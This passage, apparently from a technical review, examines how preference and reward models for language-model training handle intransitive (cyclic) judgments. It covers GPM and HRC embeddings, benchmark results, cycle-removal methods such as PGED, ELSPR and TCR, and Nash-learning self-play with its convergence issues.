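The gain must therefore come from something else that differs between the models, such as the extra parameters, the prompt-dependent scale, or the effect of the vectors on training. Zhang and colleagues found that such details matter when they ran ablations, which remove parts of the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the scale but not rescaling the vectors to length 1 gave averages between 90.2% and 90.8%, about the same as Bradley-Terry. With Gemma 2B, the same change improved the average for three of the four vector sizes. The gains also varied across the benchmark's four categories. The best Llama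 GPM gained five points on ordinary chat but lost a point on reasoning and slightly less than half a point on safety.

Huang and colleagues later retrained both models on a version of the same data, a partial replication. The replication isn't fully independent, because they built on the GPM code and were arguing for a competing model, the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC). The table gives average accuracy, with the best vector size where there was a choice.

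| Test | Base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Gemma 2B | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench, Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
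| RewardBench 2, Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

On RewardBench, GPM's lead with Gemma 2B shrank from 7.4 points in Zhang and colleagues' study to 1.2 in Huang and colleagues' study, mainly because the Bradley-Terry model did almost five points better in the second. Huang and colleagues divided its scores by 0.1 as well, which may be part of the reason. They tried only vectors of two and four numbers, whereas Zhang and colleagues got their best Gemma result with six, but the original lead was still more than five points at the two smaller sizes. Most of the original 7.4-point lead therefore seems to come from a weak baseline.

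Even if the test included cycles, average accuracy would change little when a model failed to represent them. Duan and colleagues give an invented example with five players, eight pairings and 96 games. A model that can't represent cycles gets two of the eight pairings wrong but predicts 62 of the 96 games correctly, compared with 64 for a model that gets every pairing right.

A test that could credit a model for predicting cycles would have three features that RewardBench lacks: new prompts with at least three responses each, people's verdicts on every pair of responses, and a separate accuracy score for triples whose verdicts form a cycle. No scalar model can exceed two-thirds accuracy on those triples.

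### Training a language model with GPM

Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of model to train Llama 3 8B over three rounds of self-play, in which a language model learns from comparisons among its own responses. The SPPO method rewards a response for its average win probability against the others in the sample, and the GPO method rewards it for its average log-odds score. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4-Turbo as both judge and baseline. The table shows win rates after the third round.

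| Preference model size and method | Win rate, Bradley-Terry | Win rate, GPM | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled, GPM | Extra length of GPM answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% | 17% |
| 2B, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% | 20% |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% | 22% |
| 8B, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% | 65% |

Across the three rounds, GPM had the higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons but the higher length-controlled win rate in only two, both in the first round. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, GPM had the higher raw win rate in 12 comparisons and the higher length-controlled win rate in four.

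Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may be better at recognising the value of comprehensive answers, and that the length correction penalises this. The results are equally consistent with GPM having learned to favour length. Other evidence doesn't clearly favour GPM. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the training method for length, the two models scored almost the same on the length-controlled measure, with 45.5% for Bradley-Terry and 45.6% for GPM. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, GPM had the higher average in four of 12 comparisons. The run with the longest answers scored 7.54, below the 8.03 that Llama 3 8B scored before this training.

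Cycles may also have had little effect on the results. GPO's average log-odds score is the same quantity HodgeRank uses to find the transitive part of a table. By construction, the cyclic part averages to zero for every response in the sample. So even if GPM detects a real cycle among five sampled responses, the cyclic part of their scores adds nothing to GPO's rewards in that round.

### A cycle and a response that beats all of it

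Many prompts probably have one clearly best answer and no consistent order among the rest. Suppose a fourth answer about the wine stain, D, is accurate, brief and friendly. D should beat A, B and C, which still form a cycle. Huang and colleagues point out that GPM can't represent this pattern in a single plane.

In the 0, 120 and 240 degree example, the vectors for A, B and C add up to zero. D's score against each response is a product with that response's vector, so D's three scores also add up to zero, wherever D is. If D beats one of the three responses, it must therefore lose to another.

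The same holds for lopsided cycles. A response beats any other that is less than 180 degrees ahead of it, so D can beat all three only if they lie within one half-circle. But responses within a half-circle have a consistent order, so they can't form a cycle.

Two planes are enough to represent a cycle among A, B and C when D beats all three. The first plane holds the cycle, with D at the centre, where it scores zero against everything. In the second plane, A, B and C have the same vector, so they tie with one another, and D is 90 degrees behind them, so it beats each of them.

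Huang and colleagues also claim that no fixed number of planes is enough for every cycle. Their proof takes a cycle whose members have the same position in every plane and shows that no response can beat them all. But the scores in that cycle are a multiple of those in a single plane, so their own two-plane construction, with longer vectors for the cycle, can reproduce them and leave room for a response D that beats every member. The proof therefore rules out one arrangement of the vectors, but another arrangement can represent the same preferences. The stronger argument for their model is that it can learn that one answer is better than the rest without needing a plane to do so.

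### Adding a score back

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds a single score to GPM:

s(A, B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic score of A against B

One language model reads each response once and outputs both the score r and a vector. The GPM product of two responses' vectors, with prompt-dependent scales, gives the cyclic score. In the wine-stain example, suppose A, B and C have scores of 0 and form the cycle with margins of 0.87, while D has a score of 2 and the same vector as A. D then beats A by 2, B by 2.87 and C by 1.13.

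The formula has the same structure as the 2016 blade-chest model with its r terms, but a language model now calculates the numbers from text. The model can therefore score responses that nobody has compared before.

Huang and colleagues use the board game Stratego to illustrate the mixture of rank and cycles. Higher-ranked pieces beat lower-ranked ones, so the marshal beats the miner. But the miner can defuse a mine, and a mine destroys the marshal.

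The first test of HRC used constructed data, which added a fourth response that beats the other three to cycles from UltraFeedback. Each set of four has six pairs, three with the dominant response and three in the cycle. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned the dominant response, which is the accuracy expected from getting its three pairs right and guessing on the other three. It then rose towards 100% as they learned the cycle. HRC completed the first stage faster and ended with higher accuracy than a GPM with two planes. A GPM with one plane never learned the cycle, as expected from its geometry. A scalar model could reach 83%, by getting five of the six pairs right.

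### Results on RewardBench 2

On RewardBench 2, a reward model has to pick the best of four responses. HRC averaged 57.6% with Gemma 2B, 1.2 points above the better of the two alternatives, and 71.0% with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.9 points above the better alternative.

These leads are small for the size of the test. The published percentages are consistent with six categories of 102 to 495 prompts each, which gives each average a standard error of about 1.2 points. Because the models answer the same prompts, the error in the difference between two models is probably smaller. With Llama, HRC gained nearly four points on factuality and on a category called Focus, but lost more than four on mathematics.

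Huang and colleagues emphasize the Ties category, which tests whether a model can separate valid answers from wrong ones without inventing differences among the valid ones. With Llama, HRC scored 74.5% and both alternatives scored 73.5%, which they consider evidence that HRC combines the strengths of the two. The category seems to have 102 prompts, so the difference is one prompt. With Gemma, HRC's lead over the best GPM was also one prompt.

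The ablations are not much clearer. Huang and colleagues separately removed the prompt-dependent scale, the limit on the size of r, and the rescaling of the vectors. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.1 points in nine of 12 cases and rose in the other three. One of the reduced models reached 71.3%, higher than any full version with Llama.

Like RewardBench, RewardBench 2 doesn't test cycles, since a scalar model could score 100% by putting a valid answer first on every prompt. If anything, the task favours models that can identify a dominant response, and the added score provides that ability.

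### More cyclic weight did not help training

Huang and colleagues also used their preference models for self-play training of Llama 3.1 8B, again over three rounds. Besides standard training with constant weights, they tried a schedule that gradually shifts weight from the score r to the cyclic part. The score and the cyclic part have weights of 2 and 0 in the first round, and about 1.6 and 0.4 by the third. The table gives win rates after the third round, with separate columns for preference models built on Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The AlpacaEval win rates are length-controlled, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge for Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts.

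| Preference model | AlpacaEval, Gemma 2B | AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard, Gemma 2B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 40.1% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| GPM | 40.3% | 41.1% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| HRC, constant weights | 43.0% | 40.6% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| HRC, changing weights | 44.8% | 41.9% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

GPM's length problem was milder this time. Over the three rounds, GPM scored higher than Bradley-Terry on the length-controlled measure in five of six comparisons, but never by more than 1.7 points, which is about one standard error on a benchmark of 805 instructions.

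HRC's advantage is clearest when the preference model is the small Gemma. With Llama and constant weights, its length-controlled win rate was the same as a plain Bradley-Terry model's. The schedule added 1.3 points by giving the cyclic part less weight. When Huang and colleagues reversed the schedule and began with the cyclic part alone, the win rate fell to 38.7%. They interpret this as support for learning general quality first and finer points later. It could also mean that the cyclic part is mostly noise, or that training works better with larger scores, since the schedule also increases the weight on r throughout. Comparing the schedule with a run that uses the same weights on r but no cyclic part would distinguish these explanations.

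A further run with a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, reached 52.2%, against 48.8% with Bradley-Terry. But that comparison changed both the preference model and the schedule, so it doesn't separate their effects either.

### The two parts are not cleanly separated

Training HRC on preference data and comparing the size of its cyclic part with its score does not measure how cyclic people's preferences are. The comparison would work only if these two parts matched the cyclic and transitive parts from HodgeRank, and they don't.

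The cyclic part contains no ranking only if its vectors average to zero over the responses in question. Huang and colleagues checked this for HRC with Gemma 2B and one plane and found an average of about (0.13, −0.51). Its length is 0.53, which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. They acknowledge that the cyclic part may capture some transitive signal.

That signal is a response's average cyclic score against all the others, which is −0.51x − 0.13y before scaling for a response with coordinates x and y. Because each response gets a single number, the averages amount to a second ranking within the cyclic part. The average ranges from −0.53 to 0.53, while the cyclic score for a pair ranges from −1 to 1.

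Subtracting the average vector from every vector before multiplying removes the hidden ranking. Adding −0.51x − 0.13y, times the scale, to each response's score r moves that ranking into the scores, so the model's predictions stay the same. The average must be over the responses to the prompt being analysed, because an average of zero over a whole data set does not guarantee an average of zero for each prompt.

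Even a corrected split would describe the trained model rather than the people who supplied the data. If the data set has one pair of responses per prompt, its comparisons are always consistent with a ranking, so any circulation the model predicts among three responses to a prompt is extrapolation.

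## Removing cycles before ranking or training

Many researchers treat cycles in a judge's verdicts as mistakes and remove them before ranking the responses or computing rewards, rather than using a model that can represent cycles.

### How a cycle decides a knockout

A knockout picks one response from several with few comparisons, and three responses require only two. A judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

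| First comparison | Winner | Second comparison | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

When three responses form a cycle, the one that skips the first comparison in a knockout bracket always wins, so the bracket determines the winner. The developer gets no warning, because the comparison that would complete the cycle never takes place. Similarly, when a program works through a list and keeps the better of the current favourite and the next response, and the three best responses form a cycle, whichever of them comes last in the list wins.

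Random errors make the winner depend much less on the order of comparisons than a cycle does. If a judge follows each preference in the cycle 95% of the time, a response wins about 90% of knockouts when it skips the first comparison and 5% when it doesn't. If the judge instead has the consistent ranking A, B, C and is right 90% of the time, A wins 90% of knockouts when it skips the first comparison and 81% when it doesn't.

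### Deleting the fewest verdicts

A judge's verdicts form a preference graph, with an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser. The repair problem is to delete as few arrows as possible so that no cycle remains. This example comes from *Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026), with the log-odds scores divided by ten to give realistic win rates.

| Verdict | Win rate | Log-odds score |
|---|---|---|
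| A over B | 82% | 1.5 |
| A over D | 69% | 0.8 |
| B over C | 62% | 0.5 |
| B over D | 55% | 0.2 |
| C over A | 92% | 2.5 |
| D over C | 65% | 0.6 |

Two of the four triples are cycles (A, B, C and A, D, C), and both contain the verdict C over A. Deleting that verdict leaves the order A, B, D, C, and no other single deletion works. Reversing it gives the same order. Graph theorists call the smallest set of verdicts whose deletion removes every cycle a minimum feedback arc set. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measures a judge's inconsistency by the size of this set and compares it with the size for 50 graphs with random verdicts.

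However, C over A is also the judge's most confident verdict. If each deletion is weighted by the verdict's log-odds score, overruling both B over C and D over C has a total weight of 1.1, compared with 2.5 for overruling C over A. This moves C from last place to first, giving the order C, A, B, D. If the verdicts are independent, the judge is about four times as likely to give the six verdicts that fit this order as the six that fit the order with C last. In simulations by Liu, Chen and Yan, the order with the fewest deletions was not the most likely one in 15% of sets of four items and 64% of sets of 32.

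The computation needed for exact repair grows quickly with the number of responses. Four responses have 24 possible orders, ten have 3.6 million and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion. A faster exact method finds the best order for every subset of the responses, starting with the smallest, and its work grows roughly as n × 2^n for n responses. That is about 10,000 steps for ten responses, 21 million for twenty and 56 quadrillion for fifty. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case. Exact repair is therefore practical for eight sampled responses but not for a leaderboard of fifty chatbots.

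For larger sets, researchers usually use a greedy method that Eades, Lin and Smyth published in 1993. It puts any response that loses every comparison at the back of the order and any response that wins every comparison at the front. If there is no such response, it puts the one with the most wins minus losses in the next open place from the front. It repeats this with the remaining responses, then deletes every verdict that contradicts the final order. In the example, A and B both have two wins and one loss. Starting with A leads to the best repair, but starting with B can lead to the order B, A, D, C, which requires deleting two verdicts.

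Liu, Chen and Yan developed a fast, exact method for finding the most likely order when all the log-odds scores come from points in a single plane, as in the disc game. The method adds one extra vector so that all the vectors sum to zero, sorts them by angle, and reads off the order starting just after the extra one. It works even when the preferences are cyclic, so a developer could keep a single-plane preference model that allows cycles and still produce a ranked list when needed.

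### PGED: merging judges, then removing cycles

*Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines several judges before removing any cycles. The published version, *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2026), calls the method Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoise (PGED).

Their motivation was a test in which GPT-4o compared ten answers to each question. Its verdicts contained a cycle on 64% of HumanEval's coding tasks and 38% of the questions in MATH, a set of mathematics problems. These figures don't imply a poor judge, because ten answers make 120 triples, any of which can form a cycle. If every pair has a winner, a judge that follows a consistent ranking but errs at random on only 3% of pairs would produce cycles about as often as GPT-4o did on HumanEval. Several of the ten answers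 may also be correct, and a cycle among correct programs does no harm if the goal is to pick one that works.

PGED works as follows:

1. Each judge compares every pair of responses, which gives one preference graph per judge.
2. The method adds up the judges' verdicts on each pair. Opposing verdicts cancel, and the arrow's weight is the remaining margin.
3. The greedy method removes the cycles, aiming to delete as little total weight as possible.
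4. Each response's rank depends on how many others it can reach by following arrows from winner to loser.

In the main experiment, Qwen2 72B wrote ten answers per question on five benchmarks, and three small judges (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B) chose among them. The table gives the average score of the chosen answers.

| How the answer was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 51.3 |
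| Best small judge alone, cycles kept | 52.7 |
| Best small judge alone, cycles removed | 53.6 |
| Three judges, most votes across all pairs | 53.7 |
| Three judges merged, cycles kept | 54.9 |
| Three judges merged, cycles removed | 56.1 |

Merging the judges added about two points to the best judge's score, and removing cycles added another 1.2. Some of the second gain may come from the ranking rule, which counts how many other responses each response can reach through a chain of wins. In the four-response example, A beats B, B beats D, D beats C and C beats A, so each response can reach the other three and all four tie. PGED breaks the tie by label. If the version that keeps cycles also uses this rule, it is an unusually weak baseline, because a single loop can erase differences that a count of wins would preserve.

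PGED also ranked 30 chatbots using four larger judges. Removing cycles from the merged graph raised the average rank correlation with the AlpacaEval leaderboard from 0.71 to 0.73. A language model judge produced that leaderboard's rankings, so the gain reflects slightly better agreement with another judge, not necessarily with people.

Hu and colleagues also prove that PGED recovers the true order with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of judges grows, provided that the judges err independently and less than half the time. If the true order covers every pair, majority voting alone also recovers it, because once every majority is right there are no cycles to remove. The guarantee is also uninformative for the experiment with three judges and ten answers, where the guaranteed probability is below zero.

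### ELSPR: filtering a judge's training data

A developer can also remove cycles from the verdicts used to train a judge. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare the answers of 14 chatbots to AlpacaEval questions, and then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, to imitate its verdicts. Qwen2.5-Max judged each pair in both orders, and a disagreement between the orders counted as a tie. The filter has three steps:

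1. Find groups of responses in which each can reach every other by following verdicts, treating a tie as an arrow in both directions.
2. Inside each group, replace the verdicts with an order based on the number of wins. Responses with equal wins tie.
3. Keep the training examples that agree with the new verdicts and discard the others, about 20% of the data.

This filter discards more verdicts than a minimum repair does. In the four-response example, all four responses form one group, in which A and B have two wins each and C and D have one each. The filter drops C over A because it contradicts the new order, and it drops A over B and D over C because those pairs now tie. That deletes three of the six verdicts, although deleting C over A alone would have removed every cycle.

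After training, the judges compared answers from seven other chatbots. Non-transitivity averaged 64.3% for judges trained on all the data and 50.5% for those trained on the filtered data. These percentages are far higher than the cycle rates in other studies because they measure the share of responses that belong to a cyclic group. A judge that ranks seven responses perfectly except for preferring the worst to the best would have a non-transitivity of 100%, although only 5 of its 35 triples would be cycles. A judge that chose at random would exceed 95%.

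The improvement depends on which examples the filter removes. Yu and colleagues also trained judges after deleting a random 20% of the data instead. When each judge was tested on the type of question it had trained on, non-transitivity averaged 59.9% with no deletion, 60.1% with random deletion and 46.7% with the filter.

The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Pokharel and colleagues point out that studies of intransitivity tend to report consistency and ranking accuracy in separate tables. For ELSPR, putting the two side by side is informative:

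| Judge | Non-transitivity | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max, the teacher | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on all the data | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on filtered data | 50.5% | 67.1% |

Filtering raised agreement with people by 0.6 percentage points, or about four of the roughly 650 questions with human labels. The average rank correlation with human preferences rose from 0.96 to 0.97. Agreement improved for four of the five training sets and stayed the same for the fifth, so the gain may be real. It is small compared with the fall in non-transitivity. The teacher was the least consistent of the three judges in the table but agreed most with people.

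### Topological Consensus Rewards: repair during training

*Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes preference cycles during reinforcement learning. The method is now called Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR). An earlier version of the paper calls it Deconflicted Graph Rewards and calls the cycle incidence per prompt the Conflict Detection Rate.

For each prompt, the language model samples a group of responses, and a judge, Qwen3 32B, compares every pair. The greedy method orders the responses and deletes the verdicts that contradict the order. A response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses, which GRPO then normalises. In the four-response example, wins minus losses are 1 for A and B and −1 for C and D before any deletion. Deleting the verdict that prefers C to A changes the rewards to 2 for A, 1 for B, −1 for D and −2 for C.

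The justification is the simple noise model used earlier, in which each verdict independently follows a true ranking with probability p > 1/2. Suppose the judge wrongly prefers a poor response to a good one. Any response ranked between the two forms a cycle with them if the judge compares it correctly with both, which has probability p². A correct verdict forms a cycle with any given third response with probability at most p(1 − p). Wrong verdicts between distant responses therefore appear in up to p/(1 − p) times as many cycles as correct verdicts do, or four times as many if p is 0.8.

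This reasoning fails for neighbours in the true ranking, because no responses lie between them. A wrong verdict on neighbours appears in cycles exactly as often as a correct one, so counting cycles doesn't reveal which verdicts are wrong. According to the evidence on near-ties, real judges get neighbours wrong most often. TCR is therefore best suited to rare, serious errors.

In simulations with 8 to 12 responses and values of p between 0.7 and 0.9, 85% of the verdicts that the greedy method deleted were errors, compared with 20% of verdicts overall. The simulated judge was built to follow the noise model, so the simulations test the greedy method but not whether real judges behave like the model.

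The main comparison trained Qwen3 14B with GRPO five times per method and tested it on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Method | Treatment of the verdicts | Arena-Hard score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Keeps them all | 51.6 (1.0) |
| Random removal | Deletes a random verdict from each cycle | 51.6 (0.9) |
| Random reversal | Reverses a random verdict in each cycle | 51.0 (1.0) |
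| HodgeRank | Fits single scores to all of them | 52.5 (1.0) |
| TCR | Deletes those that contradict the greedy order | 52.9 (1.1) |

TCR beat the plain win rate by 1.3 points, or about two standard errors. In a separate test with four different judge prompts, it led on every prompt, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. A small gain is therefore plausible, but two rows of the table cast doubt on whether it comes from removing cycles.

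Random removal also leaves a graph without cycles, but it produced no gain. If cycles harmed training, removing them by any method should have helped at least a little.

HodgeRank deletes no verdicts, but it accounts for 0.9 of the 1.3 points. When the judge compares every pair, a response's HodgeRank score is its wins minus its losses, divided by the size of the group. Without ties, this is the win rate on a different scale, and GRPO's normalisation removes the difference in scale. HodgeRank and the win rate should then train the language model identically, so the gap between them must come from the treatment of ties or from chance. That leaves 0.4 points for the cycle removal, which is well within the variation between runs.

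In another experiment, with Qwen3 8B, TCR scored 52.5 and GRPO with a strong scalar reward model scored 50.0. TCR's rewards came from a 32-billion-parameter pairwise judge, while the scalar model had 8 billion parameters, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of removing cycles either.

There may not have been many cycles to remove. The highest cycle incidence Liu, Zhang and colleagues report for a judge is 6.7%, on RewardBench 2 prompts with four responses each. Training groups may contain more cycles, especially if their responses are similar. If cycles are equally rare there, the repair would leave the rewards unchanged for more than 90% of groups.

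The judge prompt with the lowest cycle incidence, 2.3%, also had the lowest accuracy, 77%. It includes an instruction to declare a tie when unsure, which leaves fewer wins and losses that could form a cycle. The prompt with the highest incidence had the highest accuracy, 86%. A developer who picked the prompt with the fewest cycles would therefore get the least accurate judge.

### Removing cycles or collecting more verdicts

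Collecting more verdicts per pair also reduces random errors. If a judge is right 80% of the time, a majority vote over three independent verdicts cuts its error rate from 20% to about 10%. Unlike cycle removal, voting can also correct errors that form no cycle, such as swapping two neighbours in the ranking.

A fair test would give both remedies the same number of judge calls. One would use them to collect three verdicts per pair and rank by wins, and the other to compare more responses and then remove the cycles. None of the three methods has been tested this way. PGED comes closest, because it separates the effects of merging and repair, but its three judges need three times as many calls as one. On SummEval, where Gupta and Kumar used three verdicts per pair, repairing the remaining cycles did not improve the ranking overall.

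Other methods combine uncertain verdicts without deleting any. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes LLM-RankFusion, which aggregates the rankings of several language models, and *TrustJudge*, which aggregates the judge's probabilities.

### What repair loses when a cycle is real

All three methods assume that the verdicts reflect a true ranking, but Yu and colleagues describe a case where there may not be one. Three answers have different strengths, such as rigour and vividness. Each beats the next on two of three qualities, and the last beats the first in the same way. Yu and colleagues' filter would discard all three verdicts because each answer has one win. The judge would then train on fewer examples of questions where good answers have different strengths.

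In reinforcement learning, removing a cycle can create a preference that the judge never had. In a symmetric cycle among A, B and C, each response has one win and one loss, so all three get a reward of 0 and GRPO favours none of them. Deleting the preference for C over A changes the rewards to 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, which after normalisation are the same as the rewards from a clear ranking. Deleting the preference for A over B instead would put B first and A last. The greedy method cannot distinguish between these deletions, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule decides which answer the language model learns to write.

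Merging judges doesn't solve this problem if they represent groups of people who want different things. If three judges rank A, B and C as Condorcet's three readers did, every pair has a margin of one vote, so PGED must delete one of three equally strong majorities. Two of the three judges will then prefer another response to the one it ranks first.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TCR may filter out valid preferences when cycles are genuine. They suggest checking whether several judges agree on a cycle or whether the same pattern recurs across samples, but they leave this to future work.

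Checking need not require many extra calls. If 6.7% of groups of four contain a cycle, collecting five more verdicts on each of the six pairs in those groups would add about two calls per group, averaged over all groups, to the six already made. The remaining cycles would come mainly from near-ties or real cyclic preferences, and counting wins minus losses already treats the responses in a symmetric cycle equally.

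## What to train towards when no response beats all others

Reinforcement learning usually steers a language model towards the response with the highest score. In a cycle, every response loses to another, so none is best. A developer who doesn't want to remove some of the preferences that form the cycle needs a different target, and several researchers have proposed using a probability distribution over responses.

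### A game between two policies

A policy gives the probability that a language model will write each possible response to a prompt. In the proposed game, two policies each produce a response, and a person or a comparator picks the winner. A Nash policy is one that no other policy beats more than half the time.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. A policy that always writes A then loses 70% of the time to one that always writes C. Always writing B loses to A in the same way, and always writing C loses to B. A policy that writes each response a third of the time avoids this problem. Against a rival that always writes A, it wins 50% of the time when it writes A, 30% when it writes B and 70% when it writes C, which averages to 50%. The average is the same against B and C, so no rival can beat it more than half the time.

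Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that a Nash policy exists for any finite set of responses, with or without preference cycles. No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because it wins only half the time against a copy of itself.

In a preference cycle of three responses, the Nash policy gives each response a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%, the margins over one half are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so the policy produces C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth each. Yet A has the highest average win rate (65%), and Bradley-Terry scores would rank it first. Producing mostly C is safe because only B beats C, and A beats B so often that producing A occasionally is enough to offset this.

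### Nash learning and self-play

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang, Liu and Jin with first considering this objective for learning from human feedback. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, then developed it for language models. They train a pairwise preference model in place of a scalar reward model, and then look for its Nash policy with an algorithm called Nash-MD. Each update has three steps:

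1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy by raising their probabilities to powers that sum to 1, multiplying them and rescaling.
2. Find each response's win rate against the blend.
3. Multiply each response's probability in the blend by e^(η × win rate), where η is the step size, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a simpler method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). It leaves out the blend, so the current policy plays against itself:

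new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(η × win rate of y against the current policy)

The formula scores wins and losses on a scale from −1 to 1, which only changes the step size. Because the game is symmetric, two copies of a policy that start out equal receive the same updates and stay equal, so training one is enough. In practice the developer samples several responses, has a comparator judge the pairs, and rewards each response with its share of wins.

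*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) has nearly the same name and uses the same kind of update. It introduced SPPO, which Zhang and colleagues combined with their preference embeddings.

### The average policy and the last one

SPO's basic guarantee is that the average of all the policies produced during training gets arbitrarily close to a Nash policy as the number of updates grows. The last policy, which a developer would normally deploy, may be far from a Nash policy.

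The table follows the update on the 70% cycle, starting from probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% with a step size of 5. The last column shows how often the strongest rival response beats the policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | Strongest rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% | 54% |
| After 5 updates | 18% | 16% | 66% | 60% |
| After 10 updates | 10% | 80% | 9% | 64% |
| After 16 updates | 90% | 3% | 7% | 67% |
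| Average of all 17 policies | 39% | 35% | 26% | 52% |

When A is common, C wins more often and becomes more probable, which favours B, which in turn favours A. The policy goes round the cycle and swings further each time. A smaller step slows the growth of these swings but doesn't stop it. Subtracting one half from each win rate doesn't change the new probabilities after rescaling, and it makes the three win rates add up to zero. Multiplying by the exponentials therefore leaves the product of the three probabilities unchanged. The rescaling then reduces that product, unless every response already wins half the time. Since the product is largest at the even mixture, the policy moves away from that mixture.

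*COMAL* (2024) claims that self-play methods built on this kind of update converge only on average, while the last policy diverges. Deploying the average would mean storing every past model and picking one at random for each answer, which Munos and colleagues think requires too many resources for language models. The practical version of SPO returns the policy that does best on validation data, which the theorem doesn't cover.

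### Making the last policy converge

The blending step in Nash-MD counteracts the drift by pulling the policy back towards the reference at every update. In the example, without blending, each update near the even mixture increases the policy's distance from it by about 15%. Blending in an even reference policy with a penalty weight of 0.05 makes each update reduce that distance by about 13% instead.

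Munos and colleagues prove that the last policy converges, but their proof treats the policy as a table with a separate probability for each response, which a neural network is not. The proof also concerns a modified game that penalizes each player for moving away from the reference policy. After T updates, the divergence from that game's solution is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the penalty weight. With τ = 0.1, the bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 only after about 80,000 updates.

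The modified game's solution can differ a lot from the original game's. If the reference policy writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, and τ is 0.1, the solution for the 70% cycle is about 58% A, 8% B and 34% C. A rival that always writes C beats this policy 60% of the time.

Later methods try to remove these qualifications. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that its last policy converges to the equilibrium of the original game, without the penalty, and that the method significantly improves the language model's performance. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies policies defined by parameters instead of a table. It proves that the last policy of plain self-play converges with high probability in that setting, but finds that self-play may be unstable. It therefore adds a stabilising step, proves that the new method also converges, and applies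 a practical version to language models.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a more general method for converting guarantees about the average policy into guarantees about the last one. For one such algorithm, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. These results apply to two-player games. For games with more players, *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that this kind of self-play has no general guarantee.

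### When the target is a mixture

The Nash policy can put all its probability on one response even when other responses form a cycle. Liu and colleagues show that, if no two responses tie, it does so exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others in pairwise comparisons.

A policy that always writes the same response is a Nash policy only if that response never loses to another, which without ties means it beats all the others. Conversely, if one response beats all the others, a policy that always writes it wins more than half its comparisons against any other policy, so it is the only Nash policy.

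In the wine-stain example, adding the accurate, brief and friendly answer D changes the Nash policy from a mixture of A, B and C to D alone, although A, B and C still form a cycle. The size of D's lead doesn't matter. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the winner beats the three members of a cycle only 53%, 52% and 51% of the time.

If there is no Condorcet winner, the Nash policy mixes at least three responses. They all come from the top group, the smallest set whose members each beat everything outside it, though the policy may leave out some of the group. Liu and colleagues describe a cycle of four responses in which the Nash policy produces three of them a third of the time each and never produces the fourth.

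They argue that mixtures preserve minority preferences, and prove that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. With three labellers, the probability that one exists falls roughly as one over the square root of that number. This result has the same weakness as their theorem on cycles. In the population their model assumes, the response with the largest weight beats all the others. A Nash policy for the whole population would therefore produce only that response, unless several tie for the largest weight.

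Disagreement alone doesn't make the Nash policy mix responses. If 51% of people prefer A to B and 49% prefer B to A, the policy always writes A, and the minority never gets the response it prefers. The minority benefits only when majority preferences form a cycle, as when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

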